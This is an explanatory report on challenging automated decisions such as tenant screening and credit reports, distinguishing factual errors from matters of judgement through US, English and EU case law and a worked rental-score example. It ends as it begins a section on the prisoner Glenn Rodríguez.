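# Appeals against automated decisions: correcting factual errors and reconsidering the judgement

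## Automated decisions and the ways to challenge them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. Landlords use these systems to screen tenants, employers to sift job applications, lenders to approve or decline loans, and public agencies to grant or stop benefits. Some systems issue the decision themselves. Others give a score or recommendation to a member of staff, who may study it closely or simply follow it. Their use is growing. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites surveys of American human resources professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

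A person turned down by an automated system can object on two grounds. One is that the data were wrong, in which case somebody can correct them and run the decision again. The other is that the system's judgement was wrong even though the data were correct. Running the same system on the same data would produce the same answer, so this objection requires someone to decide the case afresh. Many real complaints do not fit clearly into either category.

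### The steps of an automated decision

Most automated decisions go through five steps. An organisation collects information about a person, turns it into the inputs the system uses, combines them into an output such as a score or a recommendation, compares the output with a threshold or rule, and acts on the result. Tenant screening in the United States is a useful example of what can go wrong at each step because regulators there have described it in detail.

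Collection goes wrong when the information is false, out of date or about somebody else. *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), a study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), found that most screening companies appear to pull court records automatically, because checking them by hand can cost seven times as much. A search on names alone can attach a stranger's record to an applicant, especially in communities where many people share a surname. Court files can also be unreliable, and the CFPB cites a study of 3.6 million eviction records that classed 22% of state eviction cases as ambiguous or false.

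An automated decision can rest on wrong data even when the original records are accurate. In July 2026 the US Department of Justice, in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), alleged that the screening company RentGrow listed separate events in one eviction case, such as the filing and the judgment, as though each were a different eviction. As a result, one applicant with two eviction cases appeared to have three. According to the complaint, the records RentGrow bought grouped the events correctly, and the company introduced the error when it reformatted them. RentGrow will pay $2.25 million to settle the case, according to the FTC, the consumer-protection agency that investigated it, so no trial has tested the allegations.

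The next step combines the inputs. Some landlords choose simple knock-out rules, while some screening companies sell a score from a statistical model. This step can contain a simple mistake, such as a wrong formula for a ratio, but more often the question is whether the inputs deserve the weight they get. The CFPB found no independent public evidence that tenant scores reliably predict how a tenancy will turn out. It also noted that two large companies, TransUnion and RealPage, define a bad outcome differently, so their scores estimate different things.

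The landlord then sets a threshold, such as a minimum score or an income of at least three times the rent. Wherever the threshold is set, some applicants who would have paid will fall below it and some who will not pay will clear it, so the landlord is also choosing how many of each mistake to accept.

In the last step, somebody acts on the result. A leasing agent who sees only "yes" or "no" on a screen cannot see that the record behind the answer looks odd. News of a correction also may not reach the person who decides. The Department of Justice alleged that when a successful dispute changed an applicant's report but not the recommendation, RentGrow told the applicant that it had notified the property of the update, but told the property only that the screening result had not changed.

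Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, put most of this into a short formal scheme. In slightly simpler symbols than theirs, let x be the true facts about an applicant and r the facts on record. Let p(x) be the real probability that someone with those facts will pay the rent, q the model's estimate of that probability, and t the threshold. The landlord accepts the applicant if

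q(r) > t

although by the landlord's own standard the right test would have been

p(x) > t.

The two can differ because the record is wrong (r differs from x) or because the model is wrong (q differs from p). Even a perfect estimate is only a probability. An applicant with a 40% chance of paying may be one of the 40% who do, so a refusal can be correct given everything those facts could show and still turn away someone who would have paid every month. The scheme is deliberately limited to whether decision makers meet their own aims, so it does not cover the objections that t is set too high or that landlords should not select tenants this way at all.

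### A rental score and three complaints

An invented example will serve from here on. A landlord's system gives every applicant 80 points. It takes off 15 for each recorded tenancy violation and 10 if the applicant's income is below three times the rent. The landlord accepts anyone with 60 or more. One applicant has two recorded violations and a low income:

80 − (2 × 15) − 10 = 40

The landlord refuses. Commercial scores are more complicated and usually secret, but this one has all five steps, and the applicant could complain about it in at least three ways.

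**"One of those violations belongs to somebody else"** is an objection about a fact, which evidence such as a lease, a date of birth or a court file should settle. *AI + Tenant Screening* (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026) reports that researchers have found hundreds of federal lawsuits over such mix-ups in the United States. Correcting the error can reverse the decision. In one of the RentGrow disputes, the report listed 15 criminal charges and the company found that the applicant did not meet the landlord's criteria. The applicant replied that none of the records were theirs, the company removed all 15, and the result changed from denial to acceptance. But a correction does not always change the outcome. Without the stranger's violation, the invented applicant scores 55, which is still a refusal.

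**"The violation was recorded, but I was later cleared."** People dispute whether this objection concerns a fact. The landlord can argue that the record is accurate because somebody did report a violation on that date. The applicant can argue that the system deducts 15 points for breaking the terms of a tenancy and that no breach took place, so the record is false or at least misleadingly incomplete. A middle position is that the entry is true and complete, and the mistake is giving it any weight.

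Cases of this kind are not rare. The Leadership Conference describes a rental applicant named Arroyo, whom a screening system flagged over a theft charge that had been dismissed. The CFPB found that eviction reports may likewise show only the landlord's initial filing, even where the court dismissed the case or the tenant won. According to the Department of Justice, RentGrow used to label as "invalid" any dispute about a record that had changed after the company prepared its report. It stopped doing so for criminal records in January 2024 but kept the practice for civil court records, which include evictions. Where a law limits appeals to factual errors, its definition of a factual error determines whether applicants like these can appeal.

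**"The record is right, but 15 points is too harsh"** is a complaint about the judgement. The file contains no error to correct, and running the system again would give 40 again. The complaint can mean that 15 points is too harsh for everybody, perhaps because old violations do little to predict whether someone will pay rent. It can also mean that the deduction is reasonable in general but wrong for this applicant, perhaps because both violations date from a long stay in hospital.

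An objection can rest on a fact without correcting any input. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give a medical example. A model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue. This is sensible for most vegans, because their diet tends to be low in iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which the body tends to hold too much iron. Every input is true and the model may be accurate overall, but its reasoning does not apply to him. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information "neglected overruling evidence" and count it among the reasons a decision maker should reverse a decision. Both kinds of objection can therefore involve facts, and they differ in whether the system used a wrong fact or never took the relevant one as an input.

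### Appeals and their neighbours

An appeal is a request, made after a decision, for someone with authority to change it. People often discuss appeals and several other protections as if one could stand in for another.

In the rental case, human involvement before the decision means that a leasing agent reads the file and makes up their own mind before any refusal goes out. This may well prevent mistakes, but the applicant cannot start the review or take part in it. Wang and colleagues also point out that reviewers sometimes defer to the recommendation they should be checking.

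An opt-out lets the applicant request a human assessment instead of an automated one from the start. The applicant has to choose without knowing what the automated score would be, and someone who does not know that a stranger's violation is on their file has little reason to opt out.

An explanation gives the reasons for a refusal but doesn't change it. Sometimes it comes with advice on how to succeed next time, which the technical literature calls recourse. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse from contesting, which aims to change a past decision rather than a future one. Recourse also assumes that the refusal was right. "Raise your income and apply again" may be useful to an applicant whose score is fair, but it is a poor answer to somebody whose file contains another person's violation.

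All of these also differ from checks on the whole system, such as an audit for bias across thousands of applicants. An audit can find that a score treats a group badly without reopening a single case. American proposals for regulating AI had concentrated on this kind of oversight when Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should have a right to contest decisions as well. They modelled this right on due process, the legal guarantee of a fair procedure.

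There is some evidence that people judged by automated systems see these as separate benefits. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be judged by. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which protections they offered. Each effect reported below is an average over all the other features.

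| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Respondents valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants or 30%, even though an appeal might be expected to be worth more when the system makes more mistakes. This fits the idea that people want a hearing partly for its own sake, but does not prove it. The survey told respondents only that a re-review was available, not how well it worked, and some may have assumed that a firm with a bad system would also run a bad appeal. Respondents were also making choices on a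 screen, where an appeal took no time or effort.

Lawmakers have combined the protections in different ways. For instance, the California and Colorado rules that take effect on 1 January 2027 differ on opt-outs, correction and appeal (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### Knowing what to appeal against

An applicant who knows only that the answer was no cannot make any of the three complaints. They need to know that there are two violations on file before they can object that one is a stranger's. To complain about the cleared violation, they need to know whether the system received the outcome of the case or only the original report. And they cannot argue that 15 points is too harsh without knowing the number. *Contesting Automated Decisions*, a paper on the transparency needed for an effective challenge, similarly lists the input data, the norms built into the inference and the decision,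 the context and implications of the decision, and who is accountable for it.

Renters often have little chance to challenge automated screening decisions. Advocacy groups told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that screening software may give a property owner a recommendation without the data or weights behind it. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025) concludes that owners and renters may then be unable to find or correct errors, and that renters may be unable to offer mitigating information. According to the report, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022, roughly 17,200 of them about inaccurate information, but these totals exclude problems that people never discovered.

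An explanation does not necessarily fill the gap. Counterfactual explanations, a popular kind, describe a change that would have altered the result. Suppose the landlord truthfully writes, "With no recorded violations, you would have been accepted." An applicant who did commit one violation will assume the letter refers to that one and will not learn about the other. Huang and Grote make the same point with a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debts or income. A counterfactual might expose the error, but it is not guaranteed to. They propose a much simpler remedy for input errors, which is to show people the record, ask whether it is right, and run the application again if it is not.

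Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that understanding a decision is different from being able to challenge it. A person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 still cannot check the figure or test what would have changed it. Stewart lists five points at which a challenge can fail: the person gets no reasons, gets reasons without evidence, has evidence but nowhere to take it, finds a forum with no standards for success, or wins but nothing is corrected. In a collection of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, people without access to evidence won 1 of the 11 cases that had finished, while those with at least partial access won 101 of 109.

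The gap is striking, but it is weak evidence that access makes challenges succeed. There are only eleven cases, one researcher coded them all, and lawyers may be more likely to obtain evidence in cases that are already strong. Stewart accepts that selection almost certainly explains some of the pattern and presents the figures as showing where challenges fail.

Access to the record can matter even after the applicant has spotted the mistake. The Department of Justice alleged that RentGrow matched people with court records using past addresses and middle names from a commercial database, LexisNexis Accurint, and that it did not mention the database to applicants who asked for their files. Such an applicant could get a stranger's eviction removed from one report without learning about the bad address that had linked them to it, and the next landlord's search could turn up the same eviction.

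## What counts as a factual error

In the strict sense used in this report, a factual error is an input that is wrong about the person or the world in a way that evidence can prove.

Under that definition, the mistake must be in an input, so a bad weight or a badly chosen threshold does not count, however unjust the result. The input must also misstate something, and nobody can judge that without knowing what the entry means. Finally, evidence must be able to settle whether the input is wrong, which excludes forecasts and matters of opinion. In the rental example, the stranger's violation meets the definition, but the 15-point deduction does not. Whether the violation from which the applicant was later cleared meets it depends on what the landlord's system means by "tenancy violation".

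Courts in England, the United States and the European Union have all had to distinguish factual errors from matters of judgement, mostly in cases about decisions made by people. They draw the line in different places, largely because they expect different people to do the checking.

### Mistakes of fact in English appeals

English law often lets people appeal from a tribunal only on a point of law, on the theory that finding the facts is the tribunal's job. The Court of Appeal's *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004) dealt with an unfairness this can produce. Two asylum seekers, from Egypt and Afghanistan, had new evidence that became available after the tribunal heard their cases but before it issued its decisions. The judges had to decide whether a mistake of fact could ever count as an error of law. They held that it could, at least in fields such as asylum where both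 sides share an interest in reaching the right answer, and they set four conditions:

1. There was a mistake about an existing fact, which can include a mistake about whether evidence on some point was available. This excludes forecasts, opinions and events that happened only after the decision.
2. The fact or evidence is "established", meaning uncontentious and objectively verifiable. This excludes questions on which there is real evidence on both sides, or which turn on whether a witness is telling the truth.
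3. The appellant and their advisers were not responsible for the mistake. This excludes people who had the right document and failed to produce it.
4. The mistake played a material part in the tribunal's reasoning, though it need not have been decisive. This excludes slips that had no bearing on the result.

The words about the availability of evidence come from an earlier case in which a woman claimed compensation as the victim of a crime. The compensation board rejected her claim without seeing a police doctor's report that supported her account. Its mistake was to proceed as if no such evidence existed, not to misread the evidence it had. An automated system makes much the same mistake when a field that should hold a fact is empty.

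Only the requirements that the fact be an existing one and that it be established define what an error is. The requirements on fault and materiality determine whether a court will act on it. If the rental applicant mistypes her own income, the input is as false as if the landlord had mistyped it, and a landlord who can re-run a score in seconds has much less reason than an appeal court to hold the mistake against her. The materiality requirement is easier to apply to automated decisions. The stranger's violation accounts for 15 of the 40 points the applicant lost, so it played a material part in the refusal even though removing it would not reverse the result.

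Few challenges have succeeded under these conditions. *Matters of fact* (Marlow and Brasted, 2010) described a planning decision that the Court of Appeal had quashed the year before as a rare example. Successes are rare largely because the fact must be "uncontentious". If the decision maker seriously disputes the appellant's version, that will often show that the fact is not established.

### "Objectively and readily verifiable" in American credit law

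The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the reports that lenders, landlords and others buy about consumers. The companies that compile these reports must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". The lenders and debt collectors that supply the data must investigate when they receive notice of a dispute. Congress did not define accuracy, so many federal courts sorted disputes into factual and legal ones. A dispute over a wrong balance was factual, while an argument that a debt was void because the interest rate broke state law was legal, and the consumer had to take it to court.

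Gia Sessa's car lease gave her the option of buying the car at the end for about $19,444, but her credit report listed that sum as a "balloon payment" she owed. The trial judge dismissed her claim, reasoning that working out what a lease requires is legal interpretation. The judge added that a reporting company could be liable only when its report didn't match the data it had received.

In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), the Second Circuit held that accuracy in credit reporting concerns "objectively and readily verifiable information", and that the status of Michael Mader's loan did not meet that standard. Mader had borrowed $18,000 to attend a seminary and later went through bankruptcy. The bankruptcy court released him from "all dischargeable debts" without listing them. Whether that included his loan depended on the meaning of "program" in the bankruptcy statute, on which courts disagreed,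 and on conflicting evidence about who had funded the lender's scheme.

Six months later the same court applied the phrase to Sessa's lease and reached the opposite result. In *Sessa v. Trans Union, LLC* (2023), Judge Merriam wrote that the Act does not require anyone to classify errors as legal or factual first. It takes little legal skill to see that an option to buy a car is not a debt. Trans Union's lawyer conceded that neither the dealer nor the credit union could have had a plausible claim to the money.

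The old distinction between factual and legal errors failed because almost every entry on a credit report is partly legal: "owes", "in default" and "discharged" are conclusions about somebody's obligations. Applied strictly, the rule would have left reporting companies answerable for little more than copying errors. The new test is how hard the question is to check, so it can exclude a legal dispute without excluding every dispute that involves law. Judge Tjoflat (2024), in *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations Incorporated*, wrote for the Eleventh Circuit that whether an error is factual or legal "is beside the point". The two timeshare buyers in that case still lost. They believed their contracts had ended when they stopped paying, but Florida courts had ruled both ways on similar contracts.

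Shelby Roberts's case is the closest to the rental example. After she moved out, her landlord billed her $791.14 on top of her deposit, partly for a new stove. She believed the landlord had invented the charges to punish her for enforcing her lease. The debt went onto her credit reports and she could not find another place to rent. Each time she disputed it, the collection agency asked the landlord whether the debt was valid, heard that it was, and confirmed it. The trial judge classed the dispute as legal because it involved fraud and retaliation. Judge Quattlebaum (2025), in *Shelby Roberts v. Carter-Young, Inc*, sent the case back for the Fourth Circuit, and spelled out what the new test means in practice:

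| More likely to be verifiable | Not verifiable |
|---|---|
| Whether somebody paid a debt | Complex fact-gathering of the kind courts do |
| Whether an alleged debt ever arose | Which witness to believe |
| A settled point of law with a clear effect on the debt | An unsettled point of law |
| Who the debtor is and how much they owe | Whether somebody acted fraudulently or in retaliation |

A complaint about a single entry can be partly about a factual error and partly about something else. Roberts alleged that the landlord never replaced the stove, which a receipt or a visit might settle, and also that he acted out of spite, which no collection agency could establish. Quattlebaum left it to the trial court to separate the two kinds of allegation.

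The test can also exclude a plainly factual question. Robbin Ward's daughter used his driving licence and social security number to rent a home in his name. She fell behind on the rent, the landlord evicted her, and a collection company reported the debt as Ward's. He sent in an identity-theft report and papers showing that he lived and worked in Colorado, while the property was in Texas, but the company decided the debt was his. A jury awarded him $500,000, but the Tenth Circuit set the award aside in *Ward v. National Credit Systems* (Tymkovich, 2026). The papers did not show whether Ward was a victim or had agreed to the plan or was covering for his daughter, so the company would have had to take his word for it.

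The trial judge had reasoned that Ward either filled in the application, let his daughter do so, or did neither, and that these are objectively verifiable facts. That seems to describe the question correctly. Evidence could also settle it, and the jury thought it had. The appeals court added that the company handling the complaint must be able to settle it without much trouble. Orrick (2026) reports a similar ruling on an allegedly forged signature.

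The Act tells furnishers to change, delete or block an item that "cannot be verified" after an investigation, and Ward argued that this should help him. Tymkovich replied that the clause applies where the furnisher concludes that further investigation would be futile, whereas this company had concluded that its information was accurate. This creates an odd incentive for a law about accuracy, because a furnisher that admits it cannot tell has to act, while one that is wrongly confident can leave the entry alone unless the consumer has objective proof.

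By Tymkovich's count, the Second, Fourth, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had already adopted the test, and the Tenth now joined them. Ten days later, the Seventh Circuit continued to ask whether an error "turns on applying law to facts" in *Sykes v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.* (2026). Cassandra Sykes had handed her house to her lender and then gone through bankruptcy, but her credit report still showed a mortgage balance of $145,952. The bankruptcy order did not mention the mortgage and advised readers to consult a lawyer about its effect. She would probably have lost under either approach. The Seventh Circuit also left room for a future case in which a document's meaning is too obvious to miss, which further narrows the difference between the two approaches.

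The court acknowledged that reporting companies will sometimes pass on inaccurate information without being liable for it. The credit cases therefore determine which errors a consumer can sue over, and some false entries fall outside that group. The boundary is still shifting, even within one circuit. Public Citizen represents a couple whose bank reported their car loan as fully paid, refunded the payment to the dealership, and then reported them as in default. A trial judge found no verifiable inaccuracy. Their lawyers took the case to the Fourth Circuit in July 2026 in *Brief for Appellants* (Blankingship, Joshi and colleagues, 2026).

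### Accuracy under Article 16 of the GDPR

Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. The article mentions the purposes of the processing only for incomplete data, but the EU Court of Justice also considers purpose when judging whether data is accurate.

The EU Court of Justice considered what makes personal data inaccurate in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), under the directive that the GDPR replaced. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. It also held that the right to rectify inaccurate data does not let candidates correct their answers after the exam, because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew on the day, and a wrong answer is an accurate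 record of that.

The judges then gave examples of inaccuracies. The examining body might have swapped two candidates' scripts or lost some of the pages, or the examiner's comments might fail to record what the examiner thought of the answers. This last example covers only cases such as an examiner writing "weak" about an answer they thought was strong. If the examiner wrote "weak" because they judged the answer too harshly, the comment is still accurate, and a candidate who wants a better mark needs somebody to mark the script again.

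*Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025) shows that the purpose for which data were collected can also help the applicant. An Iranian refugee in Hungary, a transgender man, asked the asylum authority to correct its register, which recorded him as female. He supplied medical certificates, but the authority refused because he had not proved that he had had surgery. The Court of Justice held that the accuracy of the entry depends on why the authority collected the information, and that if the aim was to identify him, the relevant fact would appear to be his lived gender identity. Officials may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but they may not insist on proof of surgery. An entry could therefore be inaccurate even if an official had copied it faithfully.

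The Court of Justice has come fairly close to the American judges on proof. In *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20, 2022), two people in the investment business wanted search results removed on the ground that the linked articles were false. The court required them to show that the information was manifestly inaccurate, using evidence they could reasonably be expected to find. They did not need a court judgment first, and Google, which like a credit bureau is badly placed to decide disputed facts, did not have to look for evidence itself.

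### Hard cases

A record that was accurate when it was made can become out of date. If the facts changed before the landlord decided, the record misstated the applicant's position at the time of the decision, and correcting it is straightforward in principle. If they changed afterwards, for example because the applicant got a pay rise a month later, the landlord relied on a true record and the applicant needs to apply again. An old violation that really happened is harder to class as an error, because the record is still true and the objection is that it should no longer count. Congress dealt with that objection by barring reporting companies from including most adverse items more than seven years old, but that rule is about relevance and does not make the older items false.

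Misleading records are more troublesome because every word in them may be correct. In *Jeffrey Chaitoff v. Experian Information Solutions*, Judge Kirsch (2023) recalls an older case in which a credit report described the victim of a credit card scam as "involved" in it. American courts treat an entry like this as inaccurate if it is misleading enough to affect credit decisions. With a scoring system, whether an entry misleads depends on how the system counts it. If it counts a dismissed eviction case as an eviction, just as it counts one the applicant lost, the total is misleading in the same way as "involved" was.

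Not every imprecise entry can count as a factual error, since few records are perfectly precise. Hodges (2026), in *Current Month (May 2026)*, describes a debt buyer that reported the date it bought a debt as the date the account was "opened". The court called this "mere imprecision" and found for the debt buyer. With an automated system, an applicant can ask more exactly whether the imprecise entry changes the value of an input that the system uses. A wrong opening date could matter a good deal if the system scores the age of each account, but it is harmless if the system ignores the date.

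A missing fact can be an error too. Jeffrey Chaitoff lost his job, fell behind on his mortgage, and then completed a trial plan of three reduced payments that led the lender to modify his loan. His credit report showed the missed payments but not the plan. Judge Kirsch held that the omission made the report inaccurate, because a lender would think better of someone who had completed such a plan than of someone with the same arrears who had not. Kirsch rejected Chaitoff's claim that the three months of the plan should be marked as paid on time, because under the plan's terms the lender credited those payments to older arrears, so he was still behind.

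Every file leaves out most facts about a person, so an omission is a factual error only when the missing fact belongs in an input the system already uses, as a payment belongs in a balance. If the system has no input for the fact, the applicant is asking for a different kind of decision. For example, the rental applicant's violations both date from a long hospital stay, but the landlord's system has no input for that. Adding a note to her file would not change her score, because no part of the system uses the note. The American right to add a short statement to a disputed credit entry has the same weakness when only a computer processes the file.

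The standard example of a factual error is a record that belongs to someone else, and it is usually a good example. In a Florida case that the trial judge in Ward's lawsuit relied on, somebody had taken out a car loan in the consumer's name with the wrong address and social security number, so comparing two documents could expose the mistake. Ward also said that the debt in his name was somebody else's, but his daughter had used his genuine papers. An appeal that only compares records will catch clumsy mix-ups but miss fraud that uses the victim's correct details.

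Categories that a clerk assigns look like facts once they are in a database. Suppose a former landlord's office received a noise complaint about an applicant, and a clerk filed it as a "tenancy violation". The applicant might say there was no noise, which is a factual claim. She might instead accept that there was noise but deny that it meets the definition of a violation. If the definition is "a written notice for breach of the lease", anyone can check whether a notice exists. If there is none, the clerk has made a factual error, like the one that turned Sessa's purchase option into a debt. If the definition is "conduct unsuitable in a tenant", the clerk has made a judgement, and the entry records it accurately, as a harsh comment records an examiner's judgement. She could also object that the definition is too broad, which is an argument about the rules.

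### When one model's output is another's input

The remaining hard case is particular to automated decisions. Suppose the landlord does not ask applicants for their income, but buys an estimate from a company whose model infers income from address and spending. The landlord's software takes that model's output as an input, and may store it in a column labelled "income", beside the dates of birth.

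Some inferences estimate a fact that already exists, such as an applicant's income. If her payslips show that the estimate is badly wrong, it is a factual error like any other, even though a model produced it. Other inferences are forecasts. If the company reports a 30% chance that the applicant will miss a payment next year, no document can show today that the true figure is 20%. Even if she then pays every month, that would not show the forecast was wrong, because most tenants with a 30% risk would do the same. Some inferences, such as a score for "reliability", have no agreed meaning, so nobody can check whether they are correct.

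A forecast can still be based on a factual error. If the 30% came partly from someone else's eviction, the applicant can correct that record and ask the company to produce a new figure, but she cannot substitute her own.

European data protection authorities took roughly this view in their 2018 guidelines on profiling. They accepted that the right to rectification covers scores and profiles as well as the data that go into them, but their example shows that this may achieve little. A computer at a doctor's surgery puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease, and he never develops it. The profile was not necessarily inaccurate, because it meant only that he was more likely than others to develop the disease. He may add a statement to his file. Colorado's legislators went further and left opinions, predictions and scores out of the state's right to correction.

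*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that data protection law leaves people exposed where they most need protection. Organisations increasingly act on what they infer about people, but the law gives people the most control over the data that organisations collect. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite *YS* (2014), in which the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigrant's file was not itself personal data, and the limits on rectification in *Nowak*. They read these cases as confining data protection law to the inputs of a decision, so that anyone who objects to the reasoning must look to other law.

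The proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which damage privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this kind of decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable. If a tenant-screening company inferred reliability from how often someone had changed their phone number, it would have to justify using that data, explain why "reliability" is relevant to renting a flat, and defend the statistics linking number changes to reliability.

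A prediction is not a fact, so someone who wants a forecast rectified can fairly be told that there is nothing to correct. But Wachter and Mittelstadt mostly want the organisation to justify its inferences, and a forecast can be unjustified without being false. Evidence can settle whether a model meets their demand for statistical reliability. If only 10% of the people whom a model rates at 30% go on to miss a payment, the model is wrong. But this error is about a population, so it shows up in thousands of cases and cannot be found in any one person's file. In Freiesleben and colleagues' scheme, it is a gap between q and p, whereas correcting a record closes a gap between r and x. Evidence may not settle the parts of the proposal about what is "acceptable", since people who agree on all the evidence may disagree about whether a landlord should use phone numbers in this way.

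The proposal makes a reasonable case that people should have more than a right to correct facts. But it does little to show that bad inferences are factual errors, and counting them as such would make it harder to say what a correction can achieve.

### A working test

Someone who has to sort complaints could ask these questions in order:

1. What does the system treat this input as meaning? The way the system counts an entry is better evidence of this than the label on the field.
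2. At the time of the decision, was there a fact that made the input, so understood, true or false? If there was not, the complaint is about judgement.
3. Does the available evidence show that the input was false? If so, somebody should correct it.
4. If the evidence conflicts, could someone with the power to question witnesses or call for more documents settle the matter? If so, there may well be a factual error, but an office that only compares records will not find it.

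The last question departs from the American test, under which an entry that is hard to check does not count as inaccurate in a lawsuit. That test may be a fair limit on what a debt collector has to do, but it is a poor definition of an error, because Ward's position would be the same whether or not the collector could discover the truth.

The test leaves some cases open. A vague category such as "unsuitable conduct" has clear instances, but also many borderline ones where a factual dispute is hard to separate from a difference of opinion. The test also does not determine whether a violation should stay on an applicant's file when nobody can establish whether she committed it, so someone has to choose a burden of proof.

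The most awkward difficulty is that decision makers control what their data fields mean. The landlord in the example deducts 15 points for a violation, and the applicant who was cleared can answer that she committed none. But the landlord could rename the field "reported violations" and still deduct 15 points. Her record would then be accurate, and she would have to argue instead about how much a report should count. The Court of Justice's approach in *Deldits* offers some protection, because the judges considered the purpose of the entry and not just the register's label. A landlord presumably collects reports of violations to find out who breaks a lease, and for that purpose a report that a court has rejected is misleading whatever the field is called.

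## Correcting the data and running the decision again

A landlord has less reason to resist correcting an input and running the decision again than any other kind of appeal, because nobody has to reconsider whether a violation deserves 15 points or whether 60 is a sensible threshold. But the process usually involves several organisations, and it can fail at any point between the applicant seeing her file and being told the new result.

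### From the file to a new decision

If the rental applicant suspects that one of the violations on her file belongs to a stranger, she needs to see the inputs in the form the system used. The original documents are not enough, because the mistake may have been introduced later, as allegedly happened when RentGrow reformatted accurate court records. American law gives people some help with this. As the FTC told the Senate Commerce Committee, anyone who refuses a person credit or a job because of a consumer report must tell that person that they can get the report free and dispute it.

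The applicant then says which entry is wrong, what it should be, and what evidence she has. The appeal process also needs a rule about who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the applicant carries the burden of proof, she may have to prove that she never lived at an address, which is hard. If the record keeper carries it, an entry that nobody can confirm comes off the file, and some people will dispute true entries in the hope that nobody replies. For mistaken identity, it seems fairer to put the burden on the record keeper, since a landlord who reports a violation ought to have a lease with the tenant's name on it.

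Next, somebody checks the entry with its source, in this case the former landlord. This does little to catch errors if the landlord only compares the entry with the database it came from, because the same error will be there. Shelby Roberts's disputed debt remained because the collection agency kept checking it with the landlord who had billed her. A better check uses a record independent of the entry, such as the lease or the court file.

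If the entry is wrong, everyone who holds a copy has to correct it. The former landlord may have sent it to two screening companies, and each may have passed it on to other landlords or used it to calculate a score. Correcting it at one company doesn't change the other copies, and a routine update from one of them can restore the error.

The landlord can re-run the decision only once the data is correct. This means putting the corrected inputs through the same calculation, comparing the new score with the threshold and acting on the result. The landlord should then tell the applicant what has changed, what her new score is and whether she can have the flat.

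Many correction procedures fix the data but don't run the decision again. The landlord's system stores the refusal separately from the list of violations, so editing the list doesn't change the refusal. The applicant still has no flat, even though her file is now accurate. She can apply again, but she may have to pay another fee, and the landlord may have let the flat to somebody else.

When a credit bureau deletes a wrong item, the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires it to notify anyone the consumer names who received the old report within the past six months, or within two years for an employer, if the consumer asks. The section doesn't require a lender who receives this notice to look at the application again, whereas Colorado's new law includes a duty to run the decision again.

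### Which errors change the result

Removing the stranger's violation still leaves the applicant short, but if the landlord also removes the violation she was later cleared of, she scores 70 and gets the flat. To see how errors combine, suppose the landlord also recorded her income wrongly, and it is really above three times the rent.

| What the landlord corrects | Calculation | Score | Decision |
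|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 − 30 − 10 | 40 | Refuse |
| Income | 80 − 30 | 50 | Refuse |
| One violation | 80 − 15 − 10 | 55 | Refuse |
| One violation and income | 80 − 15 | 65 | Accept |
| Both violations | 80 − 10 | 70 | Accept |

A material error is one whose correction changes the decision. Neither the stranger's violation nor the wrong income is material by itself, because correcting only one leaves her below 60. Correcting both would get her the flat. A landlord who tested the corrections one at a time would dismiss each error as harmless, so the test should be whether correcting every established error at once changes the decision. In the notation of Freiesleben and colleagues, the errors in a file are material when the model's result on the recorded facts, q(r), and its result on the true facts, q(x), fall on opposite sides of the threshold t.

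Others use "material" more loosely. The English Court of Appeal accepted that a mistake could be material without being decisive. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), a study of errors in credit reports, calls an alleged error "potentially material" if it concerns the kind of information that goes into a credit score. A loose definition is useful for deciding which complaints to investigate, but deciding whether the person should have got a different answer requires the strict one.

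A landlord should not refuse to re-run a decision because the error looks immaterial. With a score as simple as this one, anyone can calculate the effect of a correction in advance. But in a complicated model, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so the only reliable way to find out whether an error mattered is to correct it and run the model again.

The applicant should also see the new result even if the outcome doesn't change. If the landlord removes the stranger's violation and writes only that "the decision is unchanged", she cannot tell whether anybody ran the system again. If the letter includes her new score of 55, she knows the correction took effect, that she is five points short, and that clearing the other violation or proving a higher income would be enough.

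The new score may also make her complaint about the judgement worth pursuing. Suppose she persuades somebody that a violation should lower the score by 10 points instead of 15. With two violations on file she would score 50 and still be refused, but with one she would score 60 and get the flat.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

People cannot do calculations like these if they cannot see how a system weighs its inputs. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), an article by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, worked around this by comparing his form with those of other prisoners.

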